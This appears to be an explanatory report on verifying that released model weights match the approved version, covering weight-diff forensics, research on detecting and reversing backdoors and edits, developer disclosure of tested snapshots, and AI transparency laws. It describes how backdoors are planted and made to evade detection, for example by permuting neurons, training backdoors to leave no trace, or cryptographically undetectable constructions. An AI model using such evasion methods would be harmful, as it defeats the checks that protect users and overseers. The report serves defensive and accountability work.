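The automated tests on the 4-bit version take about 1.4 hours at the speed assumed earlier. The evaluator hashes the files on the test server, runs the tests and signs a record for e07a…. The gate then starts again from the first step, since someone could have changed the files in the meantime. The developer loses little by waiting until Friday afternoon, but can't recall a harmful open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

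## When the weights do not match

The release gate can also stop a release because a file's digest is wrong. A wrong digest alone doesn't show which weights changed, by how much or why. With a trusted copy of the approved version, investigators can determine exactly which weights changed and by how much, but working out why takes more judgement.

### From files to matrices

Investigators should work on copies and compare each checkpoint with the approved version at the same precision, such as 4-bit with 4-bit. When comparing across precisions, rounding from quantization could hide a deliberate change.

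The manifest shows which files differ. In the example release, one mismatched file out of 30 narrows the search to 4.7 GB, or about 35 matrices of 8,192 by 8,192. A wrong file size suggests missing data or an extra matrix. If all 30 files differ, a whole step, such as the merge, most likely ran differently.

Next, a script pairs the matrices in the two copies by name and compares their shapes, number formats and values. If every pair matches, only the file's layout has changed. For each pair that differs, the script subtracts the approved matrix W from the suspect one to get the difference D. It records the share of entries that changed, the largest single change, and the norm of D as a percentage of the norm of W.

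All three figures matter because a 0.5% difference in the example matrix could come from one entry that changed by 0.82, about 40 times the size of a typical weight, or from 67 million entries that each changed by 0.0001.

### Counting the directions in a change

Singular values show how many independent directions a change has. A standard calculation splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one edits, with the largest first:

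D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the v vectors. Each singular value σ is the norm of its edit, and the number of singular values above zero is the rank of D. A rank-one edit has one such value, and a second copy of a rank-16 adapter adds at most 16 in each matrix it covers. Training all the weights usually leaves thousands, which decrease gradually from largest to smallest.

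Rounding obscures this pattern. Suppose an edit should add 1.2 and 2.4 to the first row of a small matrix, and 0.6 and 1.2 to the second. The second row is half the first, so the edit has rank one, with singular values of 3 and 0. If the file can store only whole numbers, the saved change is 1 and 2 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second. The rows are no longer proportional, and the singular values are 2.62 and 0.38.

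In a large matrix, rounding errors spread over thousands of directions. If they behave like independent random numbers with a standard deviation of s, the largest singular value they produce in an n by n matrix is about 2s√n. For the example matrix in bfloat16, s is about 0.000033, so that singular value is about 0.006. A rank-one edit with 0.54% of the matrix's norm has a singular value of about 0.9, so it is still easy to distinguish from rounding errors.

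Four-bit rounding errors are much larger. With the standard deviation of 0.0019 calculated earlier, their singular values reach about 0.34. An edit with a singular value of 0.9 would still be detectable, but one of 0.1 would not. Comparing the suspect 4-bit version with the approved 4-bit version avoids most of this noise, because the same weights normally round the same way in both.

### What each cause tends to leave

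| Cause | Which weights change | Structure of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in another number format | Nearly all, each by at most half a rounding step (up to 0.4% of its value in bfloat16) | No dominant directions |
| Adapter mistake in a merge | Every matrix the adapter covers, across many layers | Few large singular values in each: up to 16 if a rank-16 adapter went in twice, up to 32 if one replaced another |
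| Localised edit | One or a few matrices, sometimes only a few neurons | One or a few large singular values |
| Further training, or a different checkpoint | Most weights in most matrices | Many singular values that fall gradually |
| Corruption | A stretch of the file that may cross from one matrix into the next | Zeros, random values or missing data |

The table can suggest what happened but cannot prove it. A single flipped bit also produces a rank-one difference, because a matrix with one nonzero entry is the product of a column and a row. In bfloat16, flipping one bit of 0.02 turns it into about 7 × 10³⁶, which is obvious damage, but flipping a different bit changes it by less than 1%, which could pass for a tiny edit.

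An attacker can also disguise the pattern by reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that this leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the difference large in every direction. The result could be mistaken for further training, so investigators should check whether a suspect matrix contains the approved rows or columns in a different order.

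The best way to confirm how the weights changed is to reproduce the change. If merging last week's adapter into the approved checkpoint produces files with the same digests as the suspect files, the merge accounts for every byte. Investigators still need access logs and interviews to determine whether someone chose the old adapter by mistake or on purpose.

### Reading the purpose of a change

Even after locating a change, investigators may not know what it does. To find out, they can compare the internal activity of the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models given extra training on a single subject. They ran each model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, averaged the differences in activity and translated them into words. For a model trained on false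 facts about baking, the words included "culinary".

An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 test models, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and broad training for conversation left little or none. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless.

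The weight difference can reveal a backdoor that doesn't change the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and tested 12 versions, half of them trained to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. For each version, they took the strongest u vectors in the weight difference, which show what the change adds to a layer's output, and translated them into words. Their best method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten for 11 of the 12 versions. The researchers already knew which word to look for, so this result isn't a detection rate.

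This method examines only the matrices that write a layer's output, so it misses a backdoor trained into the other matrices. Comparing activity or outputs could still expose those backdoors, but it failed on the ones trained to leave no trace. None of the methods worked against both kinds of evasion, so investigators should use more than one.

Finding the trigger is harder than finding the behaviour. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes an altered model describe its own change. On 100 new cases, its answers about the hidden topic scored about 4.8 out of 5 for two models with 4 billion weights. An adapter trained to name the trigger got none of the 100 right. The topic adapter was also nearly useless on models that had learned news stories.

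Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes to a model's early layers act on each token, compared with the changes in several harmless fine-tuned versions of the same original model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it identified "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this measure low, the method identified none of the eight triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

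Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites research on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights. The score for separating poisoned adapters from clean ones, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

### Investigating without a trusted copy

An outsider may have only the suspect model and the public model it was based on. The difference between them then includes all the legitimate training as well as any tampering. Minder and colleagues could still identify narrow training in such a comparison, but a small edit might be harder to find.

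Without an earlier version to compare against, any evidence of an edit has to come from the suspect weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies edits that replace one fact, made with ROME and similar methods. Such an edit can be strong enough to appear among the edited matrix's largest singular values. Removing the 11 to 15 largest singular components restored the original model's next token for 94.5% of ROME edits on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. After the removal, the Qwen model still gave the false answer about a quarter of the time.

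Youssef and colleagues also trained part of each model to identify the false answer from the edited matrix alone. The training required 600 example edits, and accuracy ranged from 88% to 99.7%.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that switching off one fixed set of weights could undo many different edits. The set made up 4.5% to 15.3% of an edited layer, and switching it off reversed 68% to 82% of edits the researchers had not used to choose it. Since the original facts came back, the edits had probably suppressed them rather than erased them.

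In both studies, the researchers knew which editing method they were trying to undo, and the edits changed facts instead of planting backdoors. Methods for undoing edits could help an investigator work out what an edit did. They are a poor way to repair a model for release, because they fail to remove many edits and nobody can confirm from the suspect weights alone that the repair is complete.

### What the proofs about undetectable backdoors cover

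There are also mathematical limits on what inspection can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results about classifiers.

In the first, the attacker adds a part that checks each input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. This works with any classifier. As long as the signature method is secure, someone without the attacker's key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof covers inspectors who can only send inputs and read answers, but an inspector with the weights could find the part that checks signatures.

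The second result covers inspectors who have both the weights and the training data, but only for two simple designs: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly rigs its random numbers. No efficient test can reliably distinguish the rigged model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to lattices. For the single-hidden-layer networks, it is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in random data.

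Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, applied the idea to two modern image classifiers, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. Their method strengthens a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. The altered models assigned between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the attacker's class, although in one case the same trigger also fooled the clean model 96% of the time. Ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points. None of the defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model.

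Eggen and colleagues prove that their change produces the same kind of hidden pattern as the 2022 construction if the original weights are independent and normally distributed, which trained weights are not. For real networks, they only conjecture that no practical test can find the backdoor, and they assume the inspector has no clean model for comparison. They also describe another team's proof for pretrained image classifiers, but that proof compares the altered model with a copy containing added random noise, not with the original.

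Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more reassuring result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If the model can learn from those examples how to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. The proof excludes backdoors written directly into the weights, so it doesn't help with tampering during release.

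A trusted copy helps. In these proofs, "undetectable" means that a model looks like one that honest training could have produced, and a model can meet that definition without matching the approved model's bytes. Eggen and colleagues' altered network differs from the clean one only in its output layer, so subtracting the two would show an investigator where the change is. This works only if the copy predates the backdoor, because if someone rigged the training itself, the copy contains the backdoor too.

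The developer should therefore keep the source checkpoint and every approved version in storage that release accounts can't write to. The developer can also store a digest of each matrix. Digests for 500 matrices take up only 16 KB, and they would show which matrices had changed even if the saved weights were lost.

### Responding to a mismatch

The release should stop as soon as the gate finds a wrong digest, before anyone knows whether the cause is innocent. If servers are already running the suspect version, the developer should switch them to the last approved one.

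Before repairing anything, the team should save the suspect files, the manifest, the logs and an image of each build machine's disk. Rerunning the failed job could overwrite evidence, and logs can disappear within minutes, as in the LiteLLM attack. Someone outside the release team should hold the saved copies, in case an insider made the change.

The team can then check the signed copy's digest against the approval record and, if they match, restore that copy. It should replace the whole release instead of trying to remove the suspicious part. When Khilar restored every weight that the trigger-finding method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

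Which tests to repeat depends on which files the evaluators tested and whether the altered version reached users.

| Finding | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The evaluators tested the approved files, and the change came later | None, if the restored copy's digest matches the evaluation record |
| A merge or conversion went wrong and the team has to redo it | All tests of the new output, unless its digest matches a version that has already passed |
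| The evaluators tested the altered files | All tests, on the correct files |
| Users received the altered version | Tests of the altered version as well, to find out what it may have done |

In the last case, the developer can also search its records of users' requests for possible triggers. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor that flags a request when the model's internal activity lines up unusually well with the main directions of the weight change. According to Khilar, it caught 56% to 100% of requests containing triggers and wrongly flagged at most 1% of others. The monitor can't reveal a trigger that nobody has used.

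If the suspect files fail the signature check, they probably changed after signing, so the investigation should start with the storage and publishing accounts. If the signature is valid, either the signing system received the wrong files or someone misused the key. The developer should then stop using that key, tell recipients to reject it, and list everything signed with it since the last release that an independent rebuild confirms. The developer should also cancel any login, key or token that could have given access to the build system, since an uncancelled key led to LiteLLM's October attack.

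The team should also check every earlier release, even if the first few match, because an attacker may have tampered with only some. A second party can repeat the merge, quantization and conversion for each one and compare digests. At the nine minutes per release estimated earlier, 20 releases would take three hours, plus any extra computation for schemes such as GPTQ.

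## What developers disclose and what the law requires

A developer can trace every difference between its shipped files and the approved version. Customers and regulators can't do this when the weights are secret, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Their main source is usually a system card or model card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, risks and safety tests.

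No leading developer appears to publish a cryptographic hash that links its safety report to a particular set of weights. Readers therefore have to judge from the report's wording which version the developer tested.

### Anthropic's statements about snapshots

Anthropic calls the model versions it saves during training "snapshots". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, says that evaluations are "from the final snapshots" unless otherwise specified. The chapter on catastrophic risks opens with a firmer statement: "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot".

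According to a passage two pages later in the same chapter, Anthropic tested several snapshots, and some of the scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" one, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Automated tests related to novel biological weapons | Final version |
| Automated tests related to known biological weapons | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
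| Experts probing for help with weapons | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated AI research tests used on older models | Not run |
| Outside tests by METR | No snapshot named |

The more detailed description is probably accurate, and the opening sentence looks like an editing mistake. Anthropic published both descriptions, so it did not conceal the earlier snapshot. But a reader who read only the opening sentence would believe every biology score came from the released weights.

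Testing a helpful-only model is useful because a refusal to answer a question about weapons doesn't show whether the model could answer it, and someone might later find a way around the refusals. But the helpful-only model has different weights from the released one, so their digests can never match. Most of the experts used a snapshot that Anthropic describes as "earlier (but representative)". Publishing both snapshots' scores on the same automated tests would let readers judge how representative it was.

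Small differences between snapshots could matter when a score is near a threshold. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A snapshot that scored 0.02 lower on the first task would have fallen below that threshold. This would not have changed the safeguards, because Anthropic already applied the ones meant for models with that ability.

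Changing a test can affect results as much as changing the model. When Anthropic recently updated the software for a virology test with images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but they are another reason to record the test software's digest.

### Results and arguments carried over

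Anthropic also relies on work it did on earlier models. Its August 2026 risk report covers its models as of July 15, and in the September card Anthropic argues that most of the report's argument about misalignment still applies to Mythos 5.1. It then discusses the claims that need updating. For example, staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than Mythos 5, so the evidence from Mythos 5.1's alignment assessment was somewhat weaker.

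Reusing an argument this way is reasonable because readers can see which parts Anthropic reconsidered. Reusing a score is riskier because the score doesn't reflect any changes from later training.

Anthropic skipped its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It may also omit trials with human participants for models that don't advance the frontier. In both cases, the decision to release a model relies partly on evidence about other models.

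### One set of weights, several products

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released on November 9.

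A digest of the weights would therefore be the same for both products, even though they respond differently to some requests. The system prompt also affects responses. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A complete disclosure would identify the weights, safeguards and system prompt used for each result.

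Safeguards can also change after the card comes out. In June 2026, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's card and explained in one correction that some of the concerns in the model welfare chapter related to "the prior version of these safeguards".

Other corrections concern the tests. Six days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". This changes the meaning of the score, because a model with no token limit can work on a problem for longer. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. A dated list of changes makes such corrections visible, but anyone who relies on a card should still save a copy and record its digest.

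The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's cards as they appear, found no meaningful differences between the introductory section of the November card and those of earlier cards (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September card explains its use of snapshots in that section, so the wording of that explanation has probably changed little.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced stricter isolation for developing and running the model, checkpoint encryption, and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before staff can use it.

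Encryption mainly protects checkpoints from theft, and only some methods also reveal tampering. Authenticated encryption adds a check value that no longer matches if someone changes the file, while simpler methods may decrypt an altered file without warning. Neither stops someone with the encryption key from replacing a checkpoint.

Evaluating a model before internal use protects the company from running a dangerous model on its own systems. If training continues afterwards, the result applies to a checkpoint that the public never receives, so the developer needs to test the model again before release.

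A card may also leave out a version entirely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

A model's name can become ambiguous. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a footnote to its Gemini 2.5 Pro card to distinguish two versions. It renamed the earlier one from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and called the newer one "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". Someone who had saved results under the original name could easily have attributed them to the newer model, a mistake that a digest beside each result would have prevented.

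Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* allows for new evaluations as the model is "improved or revised". Keeping a card current is useful, but the same title may then cover successive sets of weights. The company's public index, *Model cards*, gives a single "published or updated" date for each card. For Gemini 4 Argon, that date is October 13, 2026. The index alone doesn't show what changed then, or whether the model changed too.

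### A comparison of eight developers

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety evaluations of eight developers. It recorded that four of them ran "final rounds" of safety evaluations on the same model version they released.

| Developer and model | Same version recorded? | Areas with tests, out of cyberattacks, automated AI research and scheming |
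|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | All three |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | All three |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Cyberattacks and scheming |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | All three |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | Cyberattacks |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | None |

A "no" means only that the comparison contains no such statement, so the developer may still have tested the released version. Even with a "yes", earlier rounds of testing may have used other versions, as in Anthropic's 2026 card. The statement appears in the comparison's section on biological and chemical risks, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of tests.

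As Z.ai's entry shows, a developer's statement that it tested the same version it released is of little use unless readers also know what the tests were.

Outsiders can fill part of this gap for open-weight models such as GLM-4.6 and R1 by testing the model files, but only after publication.

### What outside testers receive

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR access through an online interface for 10 business days and let it read the model's reasoning. METR ran a few evaluations, but relied mainly on its background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

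METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also said that it did not aim to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold.

METR's published findings include the model's name but no snapshot or digest. The name appears in square brackets, which normally mark replaced wording. If METR tested the model under an internal name, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic to link that name to the released model.

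An evaluator could save some prompts and answers, then run the same prompts on the public model and compare its answers. This would catch a large difference, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because most people can use only Fable 5.1. Its safeguards block some requests that Mythos 5.1 answers, so the two may respond differently even though their weights are the same.

Safeguards caused a related problem for people who tested Fable 5 after its release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that filters checked each prompt before it reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, including the coding tool that some evaluators used, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead. The coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry.

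Suppose a test has 500 questions and the filter flags 40, which Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. If Fable 5 gets 90% of its 460 questions right and Opus 4.8 gets 60% of its 40 right, the total is 414 + 24 = 438, or 87.6%. An evaluator who missed the log entries would report 87.6% as Fable 5's score. That figure describes what a user of the app would get, but it combines results from two sets of weights.

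Anthropic also required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions.

When a developer signs a statement identifying the weights an interface served, as suggested earlier, the statement should also list any filters and any other models that might have answered. A second statement at release would let the evaluator report whether the public received the same weights.

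### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The best-known case of a tested model differing from the released one is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released as an open-weight model on April 5, 2025. Meta's announcement highlighted a score of 1417 on the popularity ranking Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, which put the model in second place.

The announcement attributed that score to an "experimental chat version". A note on one of Meta's charts described the tested model as "optimized for conversationality". Arena listed it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta released a different version for download, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

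Researchers soon noticed that the version on Arena tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis, while the downloadable version was plainer.

Within days, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking so that people could read the answers themselves, and updated its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that it had now released its open version for developers to adapt. It separately denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

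Arena then added the released version to the leaderboard. About a week after the launch, it ranked 32nd, below several models that were months old.

Meta disclosed the difference, but the disclosure was easy to miss. The launch announcement included a score from a different version of the model, and readers had to notice the word "experimental" and understand that it meant different weights.

If Arena had published the digest of the version its users rated, anyone could have seen that the downloaded files didn't match. Arena's current rule requires developers to promise in writing that they will release the identical model, but outsiders still have to trust that the developer kept the promise.

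Arena measures which answers people prefer, so we can't tell from this case whether the released model was less safe. But a developer could report safety results in the same way, putting the scores of its safest version in the headline and explaining in a footnote that this was not the version released.

### Why developers test earlier snapshots

Testing takes time, especially when it involves people. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave the teams 16 hours to produce a research plan, which independent experts graded. Repeating that for every snapshot would be slow and expensive. If outside testers need 10 business days and the developer produces an improved snapshot every three business days, the version they tested will be about three versions old when they finish.

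A technical report on assessing advanced models from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that the timing of tests can be affected by factors such as planned increases in model size and whether the developer could reverse a deployment. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once it is released, which is a strong reason to test the exact final files.

Early tests also give the developer time to fix any problems they find. A developer that tested only the final version would be under pressure to release it even if the tests found a problem.

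Developers can also argue that late changes are usually minor. A short final round of training is unlikely to teach a model how to make a weapon, so earlier test results for dangerous abilities may well still apply. The argument is much weaker for refusals and honesty, which late training often aims to change. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. When tampering is deliberate, the size of a change is almost no guide to its effect, since altering 6,144 weights was enough to plant a backdoor in one small model.

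A developer can keep most of the benefit of early testing by having experts test an earlier snapshot and running automated tests on both that snapshot and the final one. Before seeing the results, the developer sets the largest difference it will accept between the two sets of automated results. If the difference is within that limit, the developer can still use the experts' findings, with a note naming the snapshot they tested. Otherwise, the experts repeat at least the affected part of their testing.

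Matching scores wouldn't rule out a backdoor, so the developer also needs records that account for every change of weights between the two snapshots.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 70-billion-weight example release, with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall well below the compute threshold.

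Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This is the duty most relevant to tampering. It lets developers choose their protections, so a framework could satisfy it without digests, signatures or independent rebuilds. Because the duty covers unreleased weights, it doesn't clearly extend to copies of an open-weight model on a public platform.

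A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and say how far third parties were involved, by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law doesn't require the developer to assess the exact version it releases. It lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a late change or a quantized version might not count as one.

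The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly presented an old checkpoint's results as those of the released model could violate this ban, even without a specific rule about versions.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as one if it results in death or bodily injury. If the developer of a covered model discovered a swapped checkpoint before it hurt anyone, that provision would not require a report.

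### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the code and California's law.

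| Question | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test the exact released version? | Not stated | A full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, with no requirement to match files by digest |
| Must it protect weights from alteration? | Its framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights | Security measures, aimed mainly at theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
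| Must it reassess after changes? | New summary for a substantially modified version | Yes, if a change seriously undermines the earlier case for accepting the risk |
| Must outsiders review the model? | No, but it must disclose their involvement | Independent evaluations, with exceptions |

The code is stricter about changes. It gives further training after the first assessment as an example of a change that can require an update. It also calls for companies to describe the versions of a model they offer and how those versions differ in risk. Digests would fit naturally in that description, though the code doesn't call for them.

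A company is excused from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. For the first exception, it is important to establish that the two models are similar, because a shared product name doesn't show that they are.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Because of the 72-hour deadline, a team whose weights don't match should prepare a first report while it investigates why.

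Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

An annual audit comes too late to stop a particular release, but an auditor could pick several releases from the past year and ask for the evaluation record, the approval and the digest of the shipped weights for each. A developer that had kept those records could answer within a day.
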